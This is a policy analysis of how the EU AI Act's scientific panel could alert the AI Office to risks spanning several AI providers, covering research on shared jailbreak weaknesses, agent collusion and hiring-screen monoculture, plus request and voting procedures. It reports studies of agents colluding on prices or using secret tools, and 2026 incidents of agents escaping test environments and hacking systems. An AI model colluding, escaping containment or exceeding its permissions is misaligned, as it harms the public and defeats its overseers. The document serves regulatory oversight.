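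Two models from different companies may share more weaknesses than two from the same company. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the failures of three Anthropic models, one from Meta and one from Mistral onto a grid of 625 cells, each representing a kind of behaviour. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 overlapped most, with both failing in 69% of the cells where at least one did. For pairs of Anthropic models, the figure was only 48% to 55%. All five models failed in 28 cells, but the published counts leave 136 cells unaccounted for, so the panel should check the counts before relying on the figure of 28.

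Other results suggest that models with similar training may not share a weakness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that small research models trained in the same way were vulnerable to different prompts. It tested models of up to one billion parameters, with twelve at each size. The panel therefore cannot assume that a jailbreak found in one company's model will work on another's just because both used similar methods, so it has to try the same prompt on each.

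A comparison of models also has to try enough prompts. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared models' failure rates across five categories of harm and found a correlation of 0.97 between a very small Qwen model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence of a common weakness, because each correlation rested on only five data points. The paper reports that with so few points, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99, and it treats the results as exploratory. An alert that quoted the 0.97 without this caveat would be easy to challenge.

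### Evidence of a shared cause

To show a shared cause, a panel member has to identify something the providers have in common and give a reason to think it led to the failures. The academic version of this idea is the component-sharing hypothesis, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes as the idea that outcomes become more alike when different organisations use the same foundation model, or models trained on the same data.

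The experiment on identically trained models suggests how much a single component can matter. The researchers trained models with two different sets of safety data, the examples that teach a model what to refuse. Average vulnerability to the tested prompts was 0.49 with one set and 0.25 with the other. If several providers bought the weaker set from the same supplier, all their models could become easier to attack at once. But the researchers had predicted the opposite result, so knowing that providers share a component is not enough to know how it affects their models.

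The obvious next step is to compare providers that use a component with providers that do not, but there are few providers to compare. Suppose four of eight providers use the same testing contractor, and three of those four suffer a breach while the other five providers do not. If the three breaches had fallen on the eight providers at random, all three would have been among the contractor's clients about one time in 14. That would justify questions, but not a confident conclusion. A log showing that the contractor left the same network connection open at all three companies would be far more convincing, but outsiders are unlikely to have one.

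### Evidence of interaction

To establish that a risk spans several providers, the panel has to show that the harm appears when models act together and goes away when they do not. Testing each model alone is also necessary, because otherwise the panel could mistake a defect in one model for a problem caused by several models interacting.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways that groups of AI agents can fail. Agents can miscoordinate despite sharing the same goals, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude against the interests of people outside the group. The report helps the panel describe the risks it is looking for, but it mainly classifies them and does not measure how often they arise between commercial models. Adam Gleave, a co-author, now sits on the panel.

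Experiments can supply the comparison that an alert would need. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran repeated simulations of 15 scenarios, including agents competing for limited resources and agents passing work down a chain. It kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals fixed and changed only features of the group, such as who could communicate with whom, which agents it included and what it was rewarded for. If the level of harm changes in such a test, the interaction between agents is the likely cause. The simulations cannot show how often these conditions occur outside the laboratory.

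*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests pricing agents much like those in the earlier sections. Two AI agents set prices against each other for up to 1,000 rounds, and the researchers ran each condition ten times. They first checked that an agent acting alone could learn the most profitable price, and it came within 1% of the theoretical figure. Without this check, high prices caused by poor arithmetic could be mistaken for collusion. The researchers began with two agents that were equally patient and had the same data, then made them differ in patience or in access to data. The panel would need to know the effect of such differences, because agents from different companies are unlikely to be evenly matched. Such tests are slow. One full run took 48 to 72 hours, so ten in a row would take roughly three to four weeks.

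*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether competing agents would choose to use secret tools that gave them an unfair advantage. It used both downloadable models and models accessed through their providers, and repeated each game from three random starting points (seeds). That is enough to show that agents are capable of colluding, but too few repetitions to estimate reliably how often they do so. *Colosseum* (2026) addresses a case that is harder to spot, in which agents are supposed to cooperate but some have hidden goals.

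For a cross-provider alert, the choice of models matters most in any such experiment. If every agent runs on one company's model, the result is evidence about that model, and a single-provider alert could deal with it. The panel would need to test different providers' models together, then replace them one at a time, as in the earlier example of the two shops.

### Evidence of accumulation

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that mixed models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. It is closer to accumulation than to interaction, because the models screened job applicants without responding to one another. Each simulated firm used a model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm, compared with the 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, expected if the firms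 had selected applicants independently.

Each firm rejected three-quarters of the applicants, so no single firm did anything unusual. Only someone who compared all 20 firms' decisions could see that they kept rejecting the same people. Using the latest model from each of the five companies left out far fewer people than having every firm use the same model, but somewhat more than choosing models at random.

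The simulation does not show that the excluded applicants were treated unfairly. It used only 60 CVs, and some of the applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when the firms' rankings were more alike. The panel would have to show that people were losing opportunities they should have had, perhaps by asking human recruiters to judge the rejected applications.

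For a real alert, the panel would also need to know how many employers use AI for screening and which providers' models they use. Otherwise, it could show the combined harm but be unable to name the models responsible, and the most plausible reading of Article 90 requires it to name them.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to consider

Providers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) have already agreed to look at some of these risks. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists possible sources of systemic risk. Four of them involve other AI:

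- a tendency to "collude" with other AI models or systems;
- miscoordination or conflict with them;
- access to tools, which can include other AI models or systems; and
- interactions with other AI models or systems.

Other items on the list, such as the number of businesses and individuals using a model, are relevant to accumulation. Signatories also have to consider whether a risk could set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.

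All of these are prompts for a provider's own analysis. The four risks that every signatory has to assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider could treat collusion between agents as a possible cause of loss of control, but the chapter does not list multi-agent failure as a separate risk. It also refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model", which focuses each provider on its own model.

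Even a conscientious provider can only partly test these sources. It can run its agents against the public versions of its rivals' models, and it can study a downloadable model closely. If a rival's model is closed, the provider generally cannot see its unreleased versions, the filters around it, or how customers have connected it to other software. A rival may also update its model soon after the test, so the results may no longer apply.

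The European Commission's Code reflects this limit in its rules on when a provider may use another model as a benchmark for safety. The rules assume that providers know enough about their own models, but to use someone else's model, a provider needs all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including the model's parameters. Similarly, a test has to reflect how customers use similar models only if the provider knows about those uses.

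Signatories have some ways to learn from one another, though none of these requires them to test their models together. They must take account of serious incidents involving similar models, and of relevant information that the AI Office or the scientific panel sends them or publishes. The Code also encourages them to share testing methods. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

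### Whether the evidence is too speculative for an alert

A provider named in an alert could object that very little of this research concerns actual harm. Some of it tests models on exam questions rather than studying real cyberattacks, or finds collusion in simulated markets where no real customer is overcharged. Measures of similarity can also shrink or even change sign when researchers choose a different baseline. An alert can lead to formal demands on the company and damage its reputation. If the panel sent an alert whenever a new paper described a worrying pattern, the AI Office would waste time on weak cases and might take the strong ones less seriously.

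When the panel raises an alert, it asks the AI Office to evaluate a suspicion and does not find anyone at fault. The providers hold much of the information that could confirm or dispel the suspicion, such as their contractors' names and their records of how customers use the models. The panel could therefore rarely raise an alert if it first had to prove a common cause. It also does not have to wait for harm to occur.

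The Code's precautionary principle offers some further support. Signatories recognise that precaution is particularly important when scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. But the Code is voluntary and covers how providers manage risk, and the principle does not lower the legal standard for an alert.

The objection is right about an alert that rests only on general research. The leaderboard results give the panel a reason to look for shared failures, but not to suspect any particular model of posing a concrete risk. The objection is much weaker once the panel has tested the models it names. Five successful jailbreaks would be hard to dismiss as speculation if they unlocked dangerous information. For the pricing agents, the panel would want both an experiment with the providers' current models and some sign that shops were using them in a similar way.

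## What the panel can find out from providers

The scientific panel cannot order a provider to hand over anything. Its members can read what companies publish, test models that are open to the public and ask for hearings. They depend on the AI Office for confidential information, and the Office can refuse their requests. Even when it grants a formal request, only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may see the documents.

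These limits matter most for cross-provider risks, because the records that the panel would most like to compare are confidential.

### Public material, members' own tests and hearings

Panel members can read company reports and run experiments without anyone's permission. Public material can be important. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's tech commissioner, admitted in November 2026 that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. But companies choose what to publish, and they have little reason to publish network logs or a list of their contractors. Some members may also know things they cannot use, for example because they tested a model under a confidentiality agreement with its provider.

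Under the European Commission's 2025 implementing regulation on the panel, three members can ask for a thematic hearing, and the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise it. The regulation expressly allows hearings to gather evidence for an alert.

The Commission can send formal requests for information only to providers, but hearings can include other people. If the panel suspects that one testing contractor caused breaches at several companies, it can invite the contractor. It can also invite a bank that uses several models, or a researcher who found the same flaw in all of them.

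The main weakness of hearings is that the regulation does not oblige anyone to attend or answer questions. The secretariat must also publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A company under investigation is unlikely to volunteer a damaging log under these conditions, especially with competitors present. Hearings are therefore better for learning how the industry works, such as which firms test models for whom, than for establishing what went wrong in a particular incident.

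### What the AI Office chooses to share

The AI Office already holds much of the information the panel would want. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say that providers must submit serious-incident reports through a platform called EU SEND. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also use it to submit their safety frameworks, which set out how they manage systemic risks, and their model reports, which show how they apply those frameworks to a particular model. Companies that did not sign use it to explain how they intend to comply with the Act.

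The incident reports could be especially useful for comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm and the root cause. Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI*. Anyone who read the root-cause analyses together would notice if three companies blamed the same contractor.

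No rule appears to settle whether the panel may read them. The guidelines page names the AI Office as the recipient and does not mention the panel. The Code of Practice contains commitments by companies, which cannot oblige the Commission to share its files with a third party.

The Act's general confidentiality rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, leaves the question open too. The Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. This presumably includes panel members, although the article does not name them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* separately requires members to keep what they learn confidential, and the European Commission reports that all of them have signed a declaration to that effect. The drafters clearly expected members to see some confidential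 material, but these duties do not give members a right to obtain it.

The AI Office is probably allowed to share incident reports with the panel if it wants to. A provider might object that the formal procedure for requesting information restricts access to a few named members. The AI Office could reply that this restriction covers only information the Commission has obtained at the panel's request. This reading fits the wording better. A cautious official might still prefer to give the panel a summary, or to show the reports to only a few members.

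The formal procedure may not help panel members see documents that the AI Office already has. Under that procedure, the Commission asks a provider for information and then shares what it receives. Read literally, the procedure would require the Commission to ask the provider again for last month's incident report before a panel member could see it.

Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the AI Office closed a case about one company and deleted the file, the panel would be unable to compare that case with a similar incident at another company a year later. The AI Office could reduce this risk by stating from the start that it is collecting the data partly to look for recurring problems.

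### How a request for assistance works

The formal procedure is called a request for assistance. The panel asks the Commission to demand information from a provider and to share the answer. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's implementing regulation and Article 91 of the Act set out the steps:

1. A panel member becomes the rapporteur for a task. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task.
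2. At least one third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
3. The rapporteur sends the AI Office a request that names the rapporteur and contributors and states the purpose. It must show that the rapporteur cannot carry out the task without the information and is asking for no more than the task needs.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
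5. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission can send the provider a request for information. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
6. The rapporteur declares that they will use the information only for the stated purpose, and explains how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.
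7. The rapporteur and contributors get access for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend if they justify it.

The whole procedure can take much longer than two weeks. The two weeks start only when the request is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more details at any time before it decides. If it asks on day 12 and the rapporteur takes ten days to reply, the two weeks run from day 22 to day 36. If the Commission then sends its request to the provider that day and allows four weeks for an answer, the rapporteur does not see the answer until day 64. The Commission could also take longer to send its request, since the two-week limit does not cover that step, and the AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider.

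The AI Office also has a great deal of discretion. Even after it finds a request necessary and proportionate, the regulation provides only that the Office "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, which "may" then issue the request under the European Commission's *Article 91*. The regulation gives the panel no way to appeal. The main check is that the AI Office must regularly report to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, so the member states would find out if it kept refusing.

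Article 91 also contains a drafting error. It ties these requests to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph lists the qualifications members need. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the implementing regulation correctly cites. The July 2026 amendments did not correct the mistake. A court probably wouldn't apply the reference literally, because the power would then have no purpose.

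The necessity test could cause more trouble. An alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk. The AI Office could therefore tell a rapporteur who wants more information that the panel already has enough for an alert and does not need the documents, or that it has too little to justify burdening the company. Together, these answers would make it almost impossible to use the procedure to prepare an alert.

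The panel's task is to alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks, and an alert has to give reasons. A rapporteur may know that two companies' models escaped in similar ways but be unable to say what each model contributed without the companies' records. Under the most plausible reading of Article 90, the panel needs that information to name both models in one alert. Its request would be strongest if it asked only for the missing details, such as who configured the network for each test, rather than for everything the companies know about the incidents.

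### Alerts that members start themselves

Members can start an alert without the AI Office's permission, but only an appointed rapporteur can make a request for assistance. If nobody appoints a rapporteur for their alert, members cannot request assistance, even if all 60 of them want to.

The Commission has the power to fill this gap. It may appoint a rapporteur for any of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), which include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. It does not appear to have a duty to do so, because the implementing regulation uses "may" here but "shall" for rapporteurs who help national authorities or advise the Commission on measures after an alert. The AI Office has to give reasons if it refuses a rapporteur's request for assistance, but the Commission does not have to give reasons for not appointing a rapporteur.

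The European Commission's regulation is also inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. Under Article 7, the Commission does so in consultation with the chair. Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and a recital refers to one appointed by the chair and secretariat together. The difference may not matter much in practice, because Commission staff run the secretariat. In each case, members who want documents for an alert have to tell officials what they are working on and get their cooperation.

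A rapporteur already working on a related subject might be able to get around the problem. If the Commission had appointed one to study loss of control, that person could request records of containment breaches for the study. But they could use the records only for the purpose stated in the request, so if they might later want to support an alert, the request should say so.

The panel could also use its rules of procedure to settle how members nominate a rapporteur for their own alerts, if the secretariat agrees. Those rules must be public, but the Commission's page on the panel did not mention any as of its 5 November 2026 update.

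### Comparing several companies' answers

A rapporteur who wants to compare providers has to plan the comparison before making the first request. If the request to one company gives its purpose as "assessing the company's containment measures", the rapporteur would struggle to justify using the answer to work out whether a rival had the same problem. It would be better for every request to give the same purpose, such as "determining whether the breaches at these companies share a cause".

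Article 91 provides for a request to "a provider", so the panel probably needs a separate request for each company. It can send several together, but the AI Office could grant one and refuse another. If one company answers in March and another in June, the panel's access to the first answer may expire before the second arrives. The rapporteur should therefore ask that every company get the same questions and deadlines, and that the panel keep its access until all the answers are in.

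If the panel suspects a shared contractor, it needs to compare companies that have had an incident with companies that have not. Companies without an incident may be the hardest to get information from, because they could reasonably object to handing over confidential records when nobody suspects them of anything. Article 91(3) requires only that the information be necessary and proportionate for the panel's task, not that the company be under suspicion. A short question about who ran the tests would probably meet that standard, but a demand for complete test logs might not.

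Most of the panel would then have to vote on the alert without seeing the evidence. An alert needs 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, so even if the rapporteur and both contributors support it, at least 28 votes must come from members who have not read the companies' answers.

It is unclear how much the rapporteur may tell the other panel members. Members may not disclose confidential information from their panel work, and the rule makes no exception for conversations with one another. The rapporteur could probably report that two companies used the same supplier. Naming the supplier would be riskier, and sharing the contract would almost certainly break the rules. The companies or the AI Office could help by agreeing on a version of the information that the whole panel may read.

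There are good reasons to restrict access. Incident logs may explain how to carry out an attack, and a leak from one member could make every company less candid. Some members also work for organisations that deal with the companies' competitors. But these reasons apply much more to raw logs and source code than to a list of contractors. Giving all members a careful summary would be safer than giving them the files, and would let them judge the rapporteur's reasoning.

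Providers may also worry about who will see their answers later. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company that the Commission proposes to fine can get access to the case file, which might include a competitor's answers. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions, under strict terms. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, and the panel's internal papers and correspondence cannot be accessed. Still, a provider that knows its answers will be used in a comparison has some reason to write them carefully.

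### Panel members as evaluators

Panel members get the deepest access when they work as evaluators for the Commission. Article 92(2) lets the Commission appoint independent experts to examine a model on its behalf, and the July 2026 regulation lets it choose panel members directly, without a call for applications. The Commission can then demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that runs it. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. With logging off, evaluators could run the same test at several companies without the first company seeing it, which would help with comparisons.

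This access will usually come too late to support an alert. According to the European Commission, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but the Act provides for this particularly after an alert.

A panel member appointed as an evaluator may also have to give up other panel work. The Commission must consider whether the appointment would affect the member's independence in any current task and, if so, take them off that task. A rapporteur working on an alert could therefore be taken off it if they agreed to evaluate one of the models.

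Ideally, the same person would evaluate several companies' models, but the July 2026 regulation may discourage this. When the Commission checks an expert's independence, it must consider any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission and any contracts the expert had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not specify whether an earlier evaluation counts against the expert. Providers can also object to the choice of expert.

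Evaluators may also be unable to tell the panel what they found, because they have to keep the companies' information confidential and the regulation has no procedure for using it in an alert. An evaluator who found the same flaw in two companies' models could report it to the Commission, which could act on it itself or agree to share it with the panel.

### The requests and meetings of 2026

Before its powers over providers took effect in August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' cooperation. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both companies told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before the news became public, officials said on 31 July, according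 to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, published on 26 August, reports that more than 30 companies received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late given the MLex report, but it distinguishes two sets of requests. One covered copyright and transparency and went to the 30-odd companies, which had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered safety and security and went to companies that the Commission did not name.

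The safety requests are more useful for cross-provider risks. Virkkunen said on 14 October that they had gone to all major AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. She later said the requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. ECO reported that by 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers. If the answers name the outside experts, the AI Office may already be able to tell which companies share a testing contractor.

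Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. Members discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. On the same day, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The Commission had not named any company until then.

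It is harder to tell how much the panel influenced the requests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office had followed the panel's advice in asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. But the AI Office asked about those subjects in its August requests, sent more than a month before the special meeting. The panel's contribution to the next round is better documented. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. According to the European Commission, the requests to which the panel contributed asked about the breaches, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

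Access to incident reports would not be enough. Explaining the new questions, Virkkunen said the Commission had received reports from the companies but had no overall picture, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so even someone with every report could miss part of a pattern.

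Companies may also disagree with the Commission about what they must disclose. A Commission official told the press that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, a company could argue that it need not answer questions about a breach that affected only systems in the United States. The panel would still want to know about such a breach, since the same cause might lead to one that affects the EU.

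At the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work. The Commission's account does not state whether OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the November questions by then or whether members would see the answers, and it does not mention a request for assistance. Contributing questions does not entitle the panel to the replies. If the Commission was using its ordinary power to check compliance under Article 91(1), the AI Office can probably decide what to share. If it was acting on a request from the panel under Article 91(3), only the rapporteur and contributors may see the replies.

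The known questions about containment breaches went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a panel member who saw every reply could compare only those two companies. But at the October meeting, according to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

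## Voting on an alert and what the AI Office does with it

A qualified alert needs the votes of 31 panel members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. If it closes the alert, it does not have to tell the panel or the public why. If a risk spans several providers, the Office can ask them all the same questions and request the same changes, but it will probably have to justify each step separately for each provider.

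### What an alert has to contain

Article 90(3) of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires an alert to state at least the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel must also include any other information it considers relevant, such as findings from its members' own tests. The panel does not have to show that a provider broke the law, estimate the damage or propose a remedy.

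For a cross-provider risk, the facts and reasons take the most work. The panel would need to describe what each model did or could do, what connects the models, and why the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. Listing the facts that only the providers have would also help, because the AI Office could start by asking for them.

The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface, which must also let the panel correct, modify or withdraw the alert. The European Commission's 2025 implementing regulation does not specify whether changes need another vote. Correcting an email address surely doesn't need one, but adding another provider probably does, because the members have never decided to issue an alert about that provider.

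### How the vote works

The implementing regulation requires a decision by "at least a simple majority of the members". This almost certainly means more than half of all the members. In everyday use, a simple majority can also mean more votes for than against, but the words "of the members" would then add little. The EU treaties also define a simple majority in the Council, where the member states' ministers vote, as more than half of all its members.

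An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If only the 40 members attending a meeting can vote, 31 of them have to support the alert. Vacancies would lower the number slightly, to 30 votes if the panel had 58 members.

The panel's rules of procedure should cover its quorum, voting by silence and how a member proposes an alert, but no such rules appear to have been public by late November 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November does not mention any. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents businesses and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November.

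The panel can probably issue an alert without these rules. The implementing regulation itself sets the majority and only allows the panel to add "more specific procedures". A quorum would also matter little, because an alert needs 31 supporters however many members attend.

The panel might be able to adopt alerts by silence procedure, in which someone circulates a text and the group adopts it unless enough members object by a deadline. The implementing regulation requires the panel's rules to cover this procedure and does not exclude alerts from it. If silence counted as support, an alert could pass with up to 29 objections and hardly any active backing. A provider could then argue that a majority had never approved the alert. A recorded vote would be safer, especially for an alert based on confidential documents that most members have not read.

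The phrase "at least" also allows the rules to require more than 31 votes. A two-thirds requirement would mean 40. But according to a recital, the implementing regulation is meant to let the panel issue alerts "effectively", and a higher threshold would be hard to describe as just a more specific procedure.

Two features of the system could discourage members from proposing an alert. The first is that members aren't paid for drafting an alert on their own initiative, and they then have to persuade at least 30 colleagues to read it without pay. This probably deters cross-provider alerts the most, since they take more work than alerts about one model.

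The second is the role of the secretariat, which the AI Office helps run. The secretariat monitors whether the panel follows its rules of procedure, so the office that will evaluate an alert also helps check whether the panel adopted it properly. There is no evidence that officials would abuse this position, but the panel would be wise to keep its own record of each vote.

### What changed from the 2024 draft

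The European Commission's *Draft implementing regulation* (2024), dated 18 October, required a qualified majority for an alert, meaning one larger than a simple majority. Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this "an unnecessarily high bar". It argued that an alert does not automatically put a model in the stricter class and that a demanding threshold could cause deadlock while the technology advanced. The Commission's final text, adopted in March 2025, requires only a simple majority.

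The draft also appears to have let the secretariat appoint rapporteurs in consultation with the chair. This may explain why the final text is inconsistent about who appoints them.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) lists deadlines and support for national authorities among the other changes. It also reports that the Commission narrowed the test for members' independence from having no conflicts of interest to being independent of providers. Its summary warrants some caution because it also says the chair no longer needs the Commission's endorsement, which the final text contradicts.

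### One alert or several

When a risk spans several providers, the panel can cover all the models in one alert or adopt a separate alert for each model, including in each the same explanation of how the models are connected.

Separate alerts are legally safer, since a joint alert might fail as a whole if a court adopted the single-model reading of Article 90. They also make it easier to keep one company's confidential information from another. Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines, a provider facing a fine can see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings but not the panel's internal papers. It is unclear whether the provider could see an alert that the findings mention.

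Separate alerts can also be easier to pass than a joint one. Suppose 40 of the 60 members accept the case about company A's model, 40 accept the case about company B's, and members vote for a joint alert only if they accept both cases. Two separate alerts would pass with 40 votes each, but as few as 20 members might accept both cases, so a joint alert could fail. With three companies, a joint alert could get no votes if a different 20 members doubted each case.

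Conflicts of interest also make a joint alert harder to pass than a separate one. If six members have ties to provider A and another six have ties to provider B, and all of them abstain, a joint alert needs 31 votes from the remaining 48 members, or 65% of them. A separate alert about A needs 31 votes from the remaining 54, or 57%.

It is less clear which option is faster. A joint alert takes one text and one vote. But the AI Office's two weeks start only when an alert is complete, so a question about one of five providers would delay a joint alert for all five, while separate alerts about the other four could go ahead.

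The main weakness of separate alerts is that the AI Office could miss the pattern across them. It might open an inquiry into A but close the alert about B because the evidence about B looked weak on its own, even though B's resemblance to A was the best reason for suspicion. The regulation does not require the Office to consider related alerts together. The panel can reduce this risk by attaching the same annex to every alert, citing the resemblance as a reason in each, and asking the Office to decide on them together.

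Separate alerts therefore seem better when the risk comes from a shared cause or a shared weakness. But if it comes from interaction between the models, each model may look harmless in its own alert, so a joint alert makes more sense despite the greater legal risk.

### Two weeks to act or close

The AI Office must evaluate each alert and decide whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. The implementing regulation sets no test for this decision. Article 90(2) provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so even a unanimous alert does not oblige it to act.

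The two-week limit is as loose as the one for requests for assistance, because the AI Office can delay the start of the two weeks by asking for more information, and it can ask any number of questions. The regulation also sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

It is unclear who should answer the AI Office's questions. The Office may put them to "the requesting member", but an alert comes from the whole panel. The drafters seem to have copied the phrase from the rules on requests for assistance. The panel could avoid confusion by naming someone in the alert to answer on its behalf.

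The AI Office can meet the two-week deadline by deciding, as a first step, to send each company the same questions, because demanding information counts as a measure. Two weeks is far too short to investigate several companies, but Article 19 sets no time limit after that decision.

The AI Office has to inform the AI Board before it launches a measure. In consultation with the panel's chair, the secretariat must also appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on adopting the measure. The rest of the panel has no formal say. When the Office acts on several providers, the same three people should advise on all of them, or the comparison between providers could be lost at this stage too. The regulation provides for an appointment whenever the Office launches "a measure", so it would also allow a different team for each provider.

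When the AI Office closes an alert, it does not have to inform the Board or give the panel its reasons. It does have to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for assistance.

This gap would be particularly unhelpful for a cross-provider risk. The AI Office might close the alert because it thought each company's contribution was too small, saw no proof of a connection, or lacked the staff for five investigations. If the reason was a lack of proof, the panel could do more tests and send a new alert, which the regulation does not prohibit, but more tests would not solve a staff shortage.

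### Which powers can reach several providers

Article 90(2) allows the Commission to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". "Matter" is broader than "model", so the Commission could argue that it may question providers the alert does not name. If two companies had breaches after hiring the same testing contractor, for example, the Commission could ask a third whether it had hired that contractor. But the Commission must still meet each power's own conditions for each provider.

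| Power | What the Commission can do | Whether it can reach several providers |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Yes, with a request to each |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model | Yes, with an access decision for each |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, if it can justify the measure for each |
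| Designation (Article 52) | Put a model in the stricter class | One model at a time |
| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an emergency | Only where each provider appears to have broken the Act |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a provider | Only for each provider's own conduct |

Evaluation is the most useful power for risks that arise when models interact, because evaluators could connect two companies' models and watch what happens. The July 2026 regulation (in force from 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) does not mention such joint tests, but it requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the stated objective were only to measure one model's hacking ability, the provider could object to evaluators passing that model's answers to a competitor's model. The Commission should therefore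 name the joint test as an objective in its decision to each company.

The regulation would help with the practical side of a joint test, though someone would still have to pay for the tests and run them. The Commission can set minimum requirements for how quickly a model responds and how many requests it can handle. Providers may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. A daily usage cap that cut off a long pricing simulation would probably count as such a limit.

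Article 93 contains the strongest remedies. The Commission can ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. Before requesting any of these measures, it can hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could work well when a risk at several providers has the same cause. For example, if a testing contractor had been careless, all its clients could commit to checking the network settings before each test instead of withdrawing their models.

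Designation can also follow an alert, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, but it is no help against a dozen weak models whose combined effect is large.

The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under the July 2026 regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It also requires a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The second condition is a serious obstacle to using this power for risks that span several providers. If two pricing agents together caused serious damage while both providers had followed every rule, the Commission could not use the power against either provider.

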